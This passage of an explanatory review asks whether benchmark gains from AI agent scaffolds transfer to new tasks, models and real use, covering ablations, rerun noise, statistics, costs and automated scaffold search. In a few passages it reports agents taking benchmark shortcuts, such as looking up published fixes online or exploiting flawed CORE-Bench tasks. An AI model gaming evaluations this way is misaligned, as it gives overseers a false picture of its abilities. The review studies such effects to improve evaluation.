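# Whether benchmark gains from agent scaffolds transfer to new tasks, new models and real use

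## What a scaffold is and what it means for its gain to transfer

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To fix a bug or book a flight, it needs surrounding software that gives it instructions, carries out the actions it requests, shows it the results and ends the work. This software is called a scaffold, or in many sources a harness. A model together with a scaffold is an agent. Changing the scaffold can raise an agent's benchmark score without changing the model's weights. A published score rarely establishes whether such a gain holds on other tasks, with other models and in ordinary use.

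*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes an agent as a model paired with a scaffold. It divides the scaffold into six parts: what the model observes, how its context (the text it sees at each step) is assembled, the control loop, the available actions, the stored state, and the checks and limits on the run. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and finds very different designs, from a fixed pipeline with no feedback to a tree search over many possible continuations. Seven of the 13 mainly use a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result.

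### One run on a software bug

SWE-agent, a scaffold from Princeton, is a good example because its designers measured what many of its parts contributed. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, ran it mostly with GPT-4 Turbo, which is now long outdated, but the basic loop has changed little since. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. SWE-agent's tasks came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real issues from 12 Python projects. Suppose the issue is that an equation solver fails to check whether all the powers in an equation are the same.

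The scaffold first builds the prompt. The bug report comes from the benchmark, and the designer chooses the rest: standing instructions, descriptions of the commands the model may use and, in SWE-agent, a demonstration of how to use them. Codex adds messages stating which folders the agent may write to and what the current directory is. It also uses different instructions for different models.

The model replies with a short thought and a command, here to open the file `solvers/diophantine.py`. The model picked that file, but the scaffold's designer decided to provide an `open` command, along with commands for searching and scrolling.

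The scaffold then runs the command and appends the result to the prompt. The file has 3,093 lines. SWE-agent shows at most 100 of them at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. Even the size of this window affected performance. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, the agent solved 18.0% with the 100-line window, 14.3% with a 30-line window and 12.7% when it received whole files.

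The model then issues an edit command to replace lines 404 to 407 with code that contains the missing check. SWE-agent applies the edit and runs a syntax checker on it. If the checker finds a serious fault, SWE-agent discards the edit and shows the model the error. Without the syntax checker, the score fell to 15.0%. Without the edit command, the model had to change files through ordinary shell commands, and the score fell to 10.3%.

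Now comes the test run. GPT-4 Turbo usually wrote a short script to reproduce the bug, ran it, edited the code and ran it again. The scaffold determines whether the model may execute code, inside what sandbox and for how long. It also determines how much of the run the model can still see by this stage. SWE-agent shrinks every result older than the last five to a single line; keeping the full history instead gave 15.0%. Codex lets the history grow until it passes a token limit and then swaps it for a shorter version, a step known as compaction. (A three-point difference on Lite is nine tasks, so the smaller effects deserve some caution.)

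The last part of a scaffold is the stopping rule. A turn in Codex ends when the model sends a message without requesting a tool. SWE-agent also stopped any run that had cost more than $4 and submitted the edits made so far. Yang and colleagues doubted that a larger budget would have helped much, since 93.0% of the solved tasks came from runs that finished within the $4 limit.

### Scores, gains and the transfer ratio

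Separate software grades the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this evaluation software, which runs the tasks and records the grades, from the scaffold, which lets the model act. On SWE-bench, the evaluation software applies the agent's changes and runs the project's tests. A task counts as solved only if the failing tests now pass and the others still do.

The usual benchmark score is pass@1, the share of tasks that the agent solves on the first attempt. An agent that solves 54 of 300 tasks has a pass@1 of 18%. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It rises with k, so one scaffold's pass@5 isn't comparable with another's pass@1.

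Either way the score belongs to a combination. It can be written S(M, H, X), for model M, scaffold H and task set X. Public leaderboards often let M and H vary together. The maintainers of SWE-bench therefore offer a second view in which every model runs in the same minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, which they deliberately do not tune for higher scores. That view holds H fixed in order to compare models. Measuring a scaffold requires the opposite, a fixed model and fixed tasks:

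gain = S(M, H₁, X) − S(M, H₀, X)

Here H₁ is the new scaffold and H₀ is the base scaffold it is compared with. The size of the gain depends heavily on the choice of H₀. SWE-agent's 18.0% is 7.0 points above the 11.0% solved by an agent with only a plain Linux shell and a demonstration in its prompt. Without the demonstration, the shell agent solved 7.3%, which makes the gain 10.7 points. Yang and colleagues cite both comparisons, the first as a 64% relative increase.

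Transfer is the persistence of a gain when the tasks, the model or the setting change. The transfer ratio puts a number on it:

transfer ratio = gain in the new setting ÷ gain in the setting where the scaffold was developed

A ratio of 1 means the whole gain carried over, 0 means none of it did, and a negative ratio means the new scaffold makes results worse in the new setting. The numbers in the following example are invented. A team develops a scaffold with model A on 200 tasks (the search set), then changes one thing at a time.

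| Setting (invented numbers) | Base scaffold | New scaffold | Gain (points) | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search set, model A | 40% | 52% | 12 | – |
| Held-out tasks from the same benchmark, model A | 38% | 47% | 9 | 0.75 |
| Another benchmark, model A | 30% | 33% | 3 | 0.25 |
| Search set, model B | 61% | 59% | −2 | −0.17 |

When the original gain is small, a few lucky tasks can change the ratio a lot. The ratio also doesn't account for ceilings. If model B already solved 95% of the tasks with the base scaffold, no scaffold could add more than 5 points, and the ratio could not exceed 0.42. Reports should therefore give the two scores behind each gain alongside the ratio.

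### Four kinds of transfer

**Transfer to unseen tasks from the same benchmark.** Held-out tasks are those that played no part in developing or selecting the scaffold. Yang and colleagues refined SWE-agent on a development split of SWE-bench and took their scores from the test tasks, so the gain of 7.0 points was measured on held-out tasks. But these tasks were all issues from popular Python packages, and solutions were checked with unit tests. An instruction to begin by writing a script that reproduces the bug can help on all of these issues without helping an agent that has to update a spreadsheet.

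When a scaffold is moved to another benchmark, the format, the grader and often the required skill change along with the tasks. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo solved 87.7% of the Python tasks in HumanEvalFix, a benchmark of short debugging problems, compared with 47.0% for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure came from an earlier paper that used a different version of the model, so both the model and the scaffold differ between the two results. The 87.7% shows that the agent is strong, but the comparison doesn't show how much the scaffold contributed.

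**To another model.** A scaffold can help one model on many benchmarks by making up for a weakness of that model, and then help less with a model that lacks the weakness. In 51.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's runs on SWE-bench, at least one edit failed SWE-agent's syntax check. The check would help less with a model that seldom writes broken edits. With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 18.0% of the Lite tasks, against 2.7% for a base scaffold that retrieves relevant files and asks for a fix in one go. When Yang and colleagues moved SWE-agent to Claude 3 Opus, it solved 13.0%, against 4.3% for the base scaffold. The gain was 15.3 points with GPT-4 Turbo and 8.7 with Claude 3 Opus, a transfer ratio of about 0.57.

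A change of scaffold that raises one model's score can lower another's. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven scaffolds with ten models on 274 office and software tasks, running each combination once, and found no scaffold that came first with every model. Replacing Codex with an open-source scaffold called Goose raised the mean score of GPT-5.6 Terra from 66.8 to 69.6, but cut that of Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, from 62.4 to 25.9.

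**To real use.** Even a gain that appears across several benchmarks and models was measured on tasks with a complete description and an automatic grader. A user may describe the problem badly, change their mind halfway or reject code that passes the tests but that nobody can maintain. Consistency may also matter more to users than pass@1 reflects. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts, which has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

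A scaffold can be useful without all four kinds of transfer. A company that runs one model on one kind of work can benefit from a scaffold that fails with every other model, and it has no reason to care whether the gain appears on a second benchmark. But someone forecasting what models in general will soon be able to do needs much broader transfer.

### Released ability or fitted engineering

Forecasters care about scaffold gains because of an argument that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made in 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He argued that models learn a great deal in training that they cannot show, because developers make them answer at once, without tools, memory or a chance to check their work. He called removing these constraints "unhobbling". Scaffolds are one way to do it, along with further training, longer context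 and prompts that make a model reason in steps. He counted unhobbling as a third driver of progress, alongside computing power and better algorithms, and expected it to turn chatbots into something like remote co-workers by 2027, though he allowed that it might not go that far.

One of his examples is SWE-bench, where GPT-4 solved about 2% of the tasks alone and 14–23% inside the scaffold of Devin, a commercial coding agent. Another comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates models. On its agent tasks, systems built on the same GPT-4 base model rose from 5% to nearly 40%, but that gain includes the effect of additional training as well as scaffolding. The SWE-bench comparison is cleaner, but it combines two different steps. In Yang and colleagues' results for GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, going from a single retrieval-based answer to a plain shell added 8.3 percentage points, and going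 from the shell to SWE-agent's special tools added another 7.0. Letting a model look at files and run code fits the idea of lifting a constraint fairly well. It is less clear that the idea fits a choice such as showing the model 100 lines of a file at a time, which scored higher than two other window sizes.

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a post replying to forecasts like Aschenbrenner's, starts from research in which language models fail at planning and at unfamiliar visual puzzles. If these failures reflect a fundamental limit that scaffolds and tools cannot fully overcome, then his extrapolation from past progress to general AI within a few years looks much weaker.

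Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, had already tried to put gains of this sort on a common scale. Their unit is the compute-equivalent gain, which takes four steps to calculate:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of computation C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same C, with the enhancement.
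3. Estimate the training computation C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to match the second result.
4. Divide C′ by C.

On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 inside a tree-search scaffold called LATS outperformed GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about ten times as much computation to train as GPT-3.5, so they put the compute-equivalent gain from LATS at more than 10. LATS also used roughly 80 times as much computation per problem. They estimate a gain of about 400 for LATS on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, but call that figure very uncertain because it rests on a trend fitted to two data points. Across their whole survey, which also covers fine-tuning and tool use, most gains were above 5 and some were above 20.

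A compute-equivalent gain expresses a gain in units of training compute, but it is still a gain on particular tasks. Davidson and colleagues warn against reading "worth ten times the training" as a statement about the model in general, because extra training tends to help across many tasks, while an enhancement often helps in one domain. Toolformer, a model with access to a calculator, a search engine and a translation system, gained the equivalent of more than 20 times the training compute on mathematics and factual questions, but showed no significant improvement in translation. The measure is meaningless where a bare model cannot do the task at all, as with many agent tasks. Davidson and colleagues also caution that the highest figures "may not transfer to other datasets", because researchers may pick datasets on which their methods do well.

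That warning leads to a rival reading of scaffold gains, in which designers watch an agent fail on a benchmark and add engineering until it fails less, leaving the scaffold fitted to the test. The team behind SWE-agent has voiced this suspicion. It later released mini-SWE-agent, which has a core of about 100 lines of code and only the shell as a tool, and reports a score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 tasks. The project's page, *Nano SWE Agent*, states that more capable models have made much of the team's 2024 tooling unnecessary, and calls some agents "overfitted research artifacts".

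Yet the small scaffold's success fits both readings. The old tools may have released an ability that newer models can use unaided, or some of them may only ever have suited SWE-bench and GPT-4 Turbo. Transfer tests can help separate these cases. A gain from released ability should reappear on unfamiliar tasks that need the same ability, while a gain from tools fitted to a particular benchmark or model should shrink once the familiar features are gone. But transfer alone doesn't show that a scaffold released the model's own ability, because a tool that does the work itself can also produce gains that transfer. A calculator, for example, improves arithmetic on any benchmark that contains it.

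## Checking that the scaffold, and not chance or a weak baseline, raised the score

The transfer ratio divides by the original gain, so it is meaningless if that gain wasn't real. A new scaffold can score higher because of luck, looser limits or a base scaffold that barely worked. To control for luck and unequal limits, the evaluator runs both scaffolds repeatedly with the same model, settings, tasks and limits, and compares the results task by task. To rule out a weak baseline, the evaluator also has to check what the base scaffold lacked.

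### Comparing results task by task

Take 80 tasks, one run with each scaffold and success rates near 50%. If each score behaves like 80 independent coin tosses, its standard error (the typical size of its chance error) is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 80), or 5.6 points. The difference between two such scores is noisier than either of them:

standard error of an unpaired difference = √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 80) = 0.079, or 7.9 points

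A 95% confidence interval reaches about twice that far in each direction, so even a 15-point gain would be compatible with no effect.

This formula treats the two scaffolds as if they had worked on different tasks. When they work on the same ones, a task that is hard under one scaffold is usually hard under the other, and only the tasks with different outcomes help to tell the scaffolds apart. Suppose the 80 tasks come out like this:

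| Invented numbers | Base scaffold solves | Base scaffold fails |
|---|---|---|
| New scaffold solves | 34 | 11 |
| New scaffold fails | 5 | 30 |

Let b be the number of tasks that only the new scaffold solves (11), c the number that only the base scaffold solves (5), and n the total (80). Then:

gain = (b − c) ÷ n = 7.5 points

standard error of the paired difference = √{[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] ÷ n} = 4.9 points

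Pairing has cut the standard error by more than a third, but the 95% interval still runs from about −2 to +17 points. The difference is also not significant under McNemar's exact test, since 16 fair coin tosses would split 11 to 5 or more unevenly 21% of the time. Pairing helps more when the outcomes differ less often. For two scaffolds with similar scores, the standard error would be about 4.0 points if they disagreed on 13% of the tasks, but back at 7.9 if they disagreed on half, as unrelated coin tosses would.

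### Rerunning an unchanged agent

An agent's score also varies between identical runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and sampling temperature ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model always choose its most likely next token, didn't remove the variation. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, after which the agents pursued different solutions. According to the resulting power analysis, cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs, and a gain of 1 point about 36.

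Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared the effect of switching scaffolds with the effect of such reruns. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode (an open-source coding agent), and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a rerun changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching to another scaffold also changed 13%, while switching to another model changed 26%. They also found no tasks on which one scaffold reliably beat another. In a test with two Qwen models, they found 12 cases where a pair of scaffolds had different outcomes on a task in both rounds of runs. The same scaffold won both times in 5 of these cases, and the winner changed in the other 7.

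One of their results shows how relying on a single run can lead a team to report a false gain. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 other tasks, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a difference that was statistically significant even after correction for multiple comparisons. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

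Real differences are also harder to detect on small task sets. Two runs on the 45 hard tasks disagree on about six of them, and McNemar's test requires at least six disagreements, all in the same direction, to reach significance (five give p = 0.06). Liu and Han calculate that they would miss a true difference of 13 points about half the time. With 445 tasks, they could detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time.

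It follows that "no significant difference" is weak evidence that two scaffolds are equal. Equivalence testing asks for more. The evaluator names a margin too small to matter and accepts equivalence only if the whole confidence interval, usually a 90% one, lies inside it. On the 445 tasks, eight of Liu and Han's twelve comparisons between two scaffolds on one model passed with a margin of 5 points. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, averaged over four models, differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2. (Liu and Han had first set the margin at 10 points and tightened it after the runs. That made the test stricter, though a margin fixed in advance would be better.)

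### Equal limits

A time limit can determine which scaffold scores higher. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 programming tasks, twice with each of two scaffolds: Anthropic's own and deepagents, an open-source scaffold that works with many providers' models. The repository tasks were private, and the contest problems dated from after the models' training cutoffs. Each run stopped after 20 minutes. Deepagents hit that limit in 32 of its 160 runs, and Anthropic's scaffold hit it in one.

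In 11 of those 32 runs, the agent had already written code that passed the hidden tests when it timed out. Arjmandi counted these runs as successes, which left deepagents 1.25 points ahead. Under the rule in a design document written before the runs, every timeout would have counted as a failure, and Anthropic's scaffold would have led by about 5.6 points. It is defensible to measure either whether the agent produced working code or whether it finished the job, but the evaluator has to choose before seeing the results.

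Network access needs the same care. Liu and Han discarded their early runs because DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts. If only one of two scaffolds had offered a web tool, those lookups would have looked like a gain from the scaffold.

Some limits come from the scaffold itself. When a run overflowed the model's context window, Liu and Han kept it in the results and graded the code it had left. That seems right, because a user would be left with the same code. With Qwen3.8-27B, an overflow ended 11 of 45 attempts in mini-SWE-agent, which does not compact its context. Most of those 11 attempts were on tasks that the other two scaffolds also failed.

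### When the base scaffold barely works

The largest gains come from repairing something essential. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant, on 350 GitHub issues with two setups, both using the model GLM 5.1. In the bare version, the model had to write its changes as a text patch. It often got line numbers or surrounding context wrong, 69.1% of the patches couldn't be applied, and the agent solved 19.3% of the issues. In the full version, the model edited the files directly and the benchmark's software extracted the changes. Fewer than 1.5% of the patches failed to apply, and the agent solved 71.2% of the issues.

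That gain of 51.9 points, averaged over three runs per version, is far too large to be chance. But about 62% of the bare version's patches that could be applied solved their issue. This means the model could already write many correct fixes that never reached the grader in usable form. A scaffold that already submits valid patches cannot improve its score this way.

The same problem affects a stronger claim. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the scaffold often matters more than the model. They built three scaffolds and ran each with three models, twice, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

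| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved it by 2.5 to 5.0. Zhang and colleagues calculate the variance across scaffolds for each model and average it over the models, then calculate the variance across models for each scaffold and average it over the scaffolds. The average variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the average variance across models.

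Two choices push that ratio up. Zhang and colleagues picked models that sat close together on a coding leaderboard, which keeps the model variance small. Their minimal scaffold also has no retries, context compression or error recovery, so part of the scaffold variance comes from a baseline that few people would deploy. The gains from the improved scaffold to the full one were 9.0, 5.0 and 1.5 points. They also found that the ranking of models often reverses between scaffolds, but the gaps were at most 5 points on 100 tasks, and chance could easily reorder scores that close. The experiment does support their demand that anyone comparing models disclose the scaffold.

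A base scaffold can also be weak only under certain conditions, such as a small context window. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of one scaffold in a window of 20,480 tokens. The base kept the full conversation, while the new version shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. Complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 of 169 tasks, and the same settings also helped three other models. However, this gain was measured in a small window, and Liu and Han gave their Qwen models one more than six times as large.

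### Finished scaffolds compared with one another

When both scaffolds are mature products for the same kind of work, the differences are usually much smaller. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source coding scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks and found differences of 0 to 8 points. The largest difference had a 95% interval of −18 to 0. Arjmandi also compared OpenAI's Codex with deepagents on GPT-5.5 and found Codex ahead by 1.25 points, with an interval of −4.4 to +6.9. Neither study establishes that the scaffolds are equivalent, as Arjmandi states, and Arjmandi deliberately chose a set of 80 tasks that over-represents those on which the Anthropic and OpenAI agents had disagreed.

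*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares three larger scaffolds with a minimal one, mini-SWE-agent, on 58 chains of coding tasks. The larger scaffolds were Codex, OpenHands (another open-source coding agent) and pi, each run with four recent models. None of the twelve combinations beat mini-SWE-agent. The confidence interval for the difference includes zero in seven combinations and lies wholly below zero in the other five. The largest drop was 29.3 points, for GLM-5.3-Flash in Codex. That model broke existing tests much more often under all three larger scaffolds than under mini-SWE-agent.

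General-purpose scaffolds differ more when they take on coding. Zheng and colleagues gave several of them the full connection to the benchmark and averaged three runs of each on all 350 issues. The dollar figures are the cost of one complete run:

| Scaffold | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1% ($389) | 62.8% ($104) | 81.7% ($36) |
| OpenClaw | 71.2% ($338) | 60.9% ($87) | 79.8% ($50) |
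| ZeroClaw | 69.7% ($391) | 58.3% ($69) | 76.1% ($99) |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1% ($513) | 56.8% ($91) | 76.5% ($41) |
| nanobot | 68.7% ($525) | 52.5% ($175) | 79.6% ($78) |
| GenericAgent | 62.9% ($86) | 38.5% ($39) | 71.5% ($12) |

Hermes Agent came first with every model, whereas Liu and Han found no consistent leader among their three coding products. The widest gap was 24.3 points, with Qwen 3.6-flash, but much of it comes from GenericAgent, which came last on these tasks with every model. Without GenericAgent, the gaps shrink to 4.4, 10.3 and 5.6 points, which are still real differences.

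On Harness-Bench, a set of office and software tasks from Yao and colleagues, the best and worst of seven scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the ten models. Some of that gap is due to chance, because it compares the highest and lowest of seven single runs. If the scaffolds were identical, the gap would still average about 2.7 times the run-to-run standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical in Bjarnason and colleagues' data, the average gap would be about 4 points.

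Yao and colleagues also tested whether different models really do better with different scaffolds. They chose the best scaffold for each model on some of the tasks and tested it on the rest. Compared with using one scaffold for all models, this changed the mean score by no more than 0.14 points but raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points. The choice of scaffold therefore seems to matter more for completing tasks in full than for average partial credit.

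### Effects that belong to one model or one kind of task

The tenth model in Harness-Bench, Qwen3.8-27B, varied by 39.2 points between scaffolds, mainly because it scored badly in Goose and nanobot. Part of the problem in Goose was that the model repeatedly tried to call a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have, while other models read the files through the shell, but those calls affected only 33 of 261 inspected tasks. In other runs the model worked out what to do but never wrote the files. Across the ten models, those with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds (rank correlation −0.76), which suggests that a strong model can work around an awkward scaffold.

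Liu and Han traced a similar failure to a single setting. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the 445 tasks. When a response hit the maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue and OpenCode did not. Thirty-four OpenCode runs ended at that limit, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit increased OpenCode's successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which fits the explanation but was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks, and the two were less than 2 points apart on the 445 others.

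A scaffold with more features doesn't necessarily suit a model better. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, the coding model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in a minimal scaffold and 34.9% in the more elaborate R2E-Gym, over ten runs each. DeepSWE-preview, which its developers had trained in R2E-Gym, scored 3 points higher in R2E-Gym than in the minimal scaffold.

Averages can also hide opposite effects. Arjmandi's difference of −1.25 points for Claude Opus 4.8 combines a loss with a gain. Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points worse than deepagents on 61 repository tasks and 23.7 points better on 19 contest problems:

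(61/80) × (−9.0) + (19/80) × 23.7 = −1.25

If the task labels had nothing to do with the effect, a contrast this strong would arise by chance about 3 times in 1,000. But Arjmandi chose how to divide the tasks after seeing the results, and 19 problems is a small sample, so the split needs to be tested on new data. The pattern could not appear with GPT-5.5 because both scaffolds solved every contest problem.

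### The CORE-Bench gap

In CORE-Bench, an agent must reproduce particular results from a scientific paper using the paper's code and data. The hardest level has 45 tasks. On these, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison led from Princeton, listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 42.2% with CORE-Agent, the benchmark's original scaffold, and at 77.8% with Claude Code. The difference of 35.6 points, or 16 tasks, became a popular example of how much a scaffold can raise a score.

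Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, then went through the agents' logs. They found shortcuts in 20 tasks and errors in 15, including wrong reference answers, faulty grading and tasks that no agent could solve. They corrected some tasks, removed others and added ten, which left a revised set of 39. On this set, Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% under both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, and 89.7% under Claude Code. The gap between CORE-Agent and Claude Code had shrunk to three tasks.

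The corrections probably explain part of this but can't explain all of it. CORE-Agent had failed 26 of the old tasks. Even if those included all 15 faulty tasks and every one became a success, its score on the old set would have reached only 75.6%. The rest must come from the different mix of tasks, luck, or changes to the scaffold and its settings, and the published scores don't separate these causes. Separating them would require regrading the old runs with the corrected answers and then rerunning both scaffolds on the tasks common to the two versions.

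The scaffold still mattered after the corrections. On the same 39 tasks, GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort scored 51.3% under CORE-Agent and 94.9% under Codex, a difference of 17 tasks, while Opus 4.6 solved all 39 under CORE-Agent. GPT-5.4 took the answer from an image of a figure 56% of the time under CORE-Agent and 1% of the time under Codex. Across the models, when agents gave up on a paper's original code and turned to an image, they were right only about half the time.

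Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks with CORE-Agent and 32 with OpenCode, but the results differed on 12 tasks (31%). It therefore solved six tasks with each scaffold that it missed with the other. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve, and note that at least one of three scaffolds succeeded on every task.

Chance could produce much of this result. If every task had an 82% chance of success on each attempt, two runs of the same agent would disagree on about 30% of tasks (2 × 0.82 × 0.18), and at least one of three attempts would succeed on nearly every task. Real reruns disagree less (the median in Liu and Han's study was 13%) because some tasks are always easy, so the 31% disagreement is some evidence of a real difference. But Opus 4.5 ran with extended reasoning on in OpenCode and off in CORE-Agent, so the scaffold wasn't the only thing that changed.

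### Equal scores at different costs

Scaffolds that solve the same number of tasks can differ greatly in cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, Liu and Han found no detectable difference in success between Claude Code and OpenCode, but each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive of the three scaffolds cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest.

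These differences come from the length of the instructions and tool descriptions sent with every step, the amount of history the scaffold keeps, and the number of steps. The fixed text is 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because it averaged 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and its history grew with each step. Spending more doesn't reliably improve results. In Harness-Bench, nanobot with GPT-5.6 Sol cost almost three times as much per task as OpenClaw and completed fewer tasks in full.

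The largest published ratio in token use between scaffolds is doubtful. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, with similar success rates. But their figures for Goose with Qwen 3.6 Plus work out at roughly 750 tokens per turn, which is implausibly low for a scaffold that resends its instructions and the conversation at every turn. They took Goose's total from a different field than the other scaffolds' totals, and acknowledge that accounting differences may contribute to the gap. In Harness-Bench, which used other tasks and models, OpenCode averaged 331,000 tokens per task and Goose 249,000, a ratio of about 1.3.

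The first version of Arjmandi's study counted some cached tokens twice. Some agent software includes cached text, which providers bill at a lower rate, in its count of input tokens, and some doesn't. The study added cached tokens to a count that already included them. After the correction, a solved task with GPT-5.5 cost 1.2 times as much in deepagents as in Codex. With Opus 4.8, it cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much in deepagents as in Anthropic's scaffold. However, 58 of the Opus runs left no usage record, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on which scaffold incurred the unrecorded costs.

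## Separating better design from benchmark shortcuts and extra compute

A gain can have little to do with better design even if it persists across reruns, under equal limits and against a sound base scaffold. The new scaffold may exploit a quirk of the benchmark or simply call the model more often. Automatic methods make both more likely because they try dozens of scaffolds and keep the one that scores highest.

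### How scaffold evolution works

Scaffold evolution automates work that engineers otherwise do by hand: reading failed runs, guessing the cause and changing the code. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, describe a simple version with two models. The executor attempts the tasks, and its weights never change. The proposer edits the scaffold around it. In their experiments the proposer was Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code. The loop goes as follows:

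1. Run the executor on the search set in one or more starting scaffolds.
2. Store each scaffold's code, its scores and its traces (the full records of prompts, tool calls and outputs) in a folder.
3. Let the proposer read the folder and write new scaffolds.
4. Drop any that fail a quick check that they work at all, run the rest on the search set, and store the results.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the best scaffold.

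A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds. The traces seem to matter most. In a text classification experiment, the best scaffold reached 41.3% accuracy on the search set when the proposer saw only code and scores, 38.7% when it also saw written summaries, and 56.7% when it had the raw traces. But traces that show why an agent failed can also reveal benchmark shortcuts, such as one answer always being right.

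Picking the highest-scoring scaffold also inflates its score. Suppose 40 scaffolds are equally good and each score has a typical chance error of 3 points. On average, the top scorer will then look about 6.5 points better than it is. Only a fresh test of that scaffold removes this bias.

### What Meta-Harness achieved

Lee and colleagues tried the method on three kinds of work. In text classification, with GPT-OSS-120B as the executor, the evolved scaffold averaged 48.6% on held-out examples from three datasets, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the strongest hand-designed scaffold they tested. It beat ACE by 16 points on predicting criminal charges and 9 on diagnosing diseases but trailed by 2 on a chemistry task, for an average gain of 7.7 points. On nine datasets not used in the search, its average lead over ACE was 2.9 points, a transfer ratio of 0.38 (2.9/7.7).

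For mathematics, the scaffold retrieves solved problems from a collection of more than 500,000 and shows them to the model as examples. The search ran for 40 rounds on 250 olympiad problems and produced 109 candidates. The best one sorts each problem into combinatorics, geometry, number theory or other, and applies a different retrieval rule to each group. On 200 new problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level, it raised the average score of five models from 34.1% to 38.8%. This is the 4.7-point gain reported in the paper's abstract.

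The abstract describes all five models as held-out, but Lee and colleagues had used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, to select the scaffold. Including it didn't inflate the average gain of 4.7 points, since the gain was 3.0 points on GPT-OSS-20B and averaged about 5.1 on the other four. The choice of baseline matters more. The 4.7 points are measured against no retrieval, and BM25, a standard keyword search over the same collection, gained 3.4 points by itself. The evolved rules added 1.3 points to that, or fewer than three problems in 200.

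The third test was Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 hard tasks that an agent must complete on a command line. Lee and colleagues ran both the search and the final evaluation on the same 89 tasks. They describe this as a discovery problem, where the goal is to find the best configuration for one contested benchmark, and argue that splitting so few tasks would have weakened the search. With Claude Opus 4.6, the evolved scaffold scored 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, the hand-built scaffold it started from. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the evolved scaffold scored 37.6% and Terminus-KIRA scored 33.7%.

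The first six rounds all scored below the starting point. The proposer's first two attempts, which lost 5.6 and 6.7 points, had both added an instruction to clean up files, and it attributed the losses to that instruction. That explanation may be right, but the scores were also noisy. If 13% of outcomes change on a rerun, as in Liu and Han's coding study, two runs of an unchanged scaffold on 89 tasks will typically differ by about 4 points.

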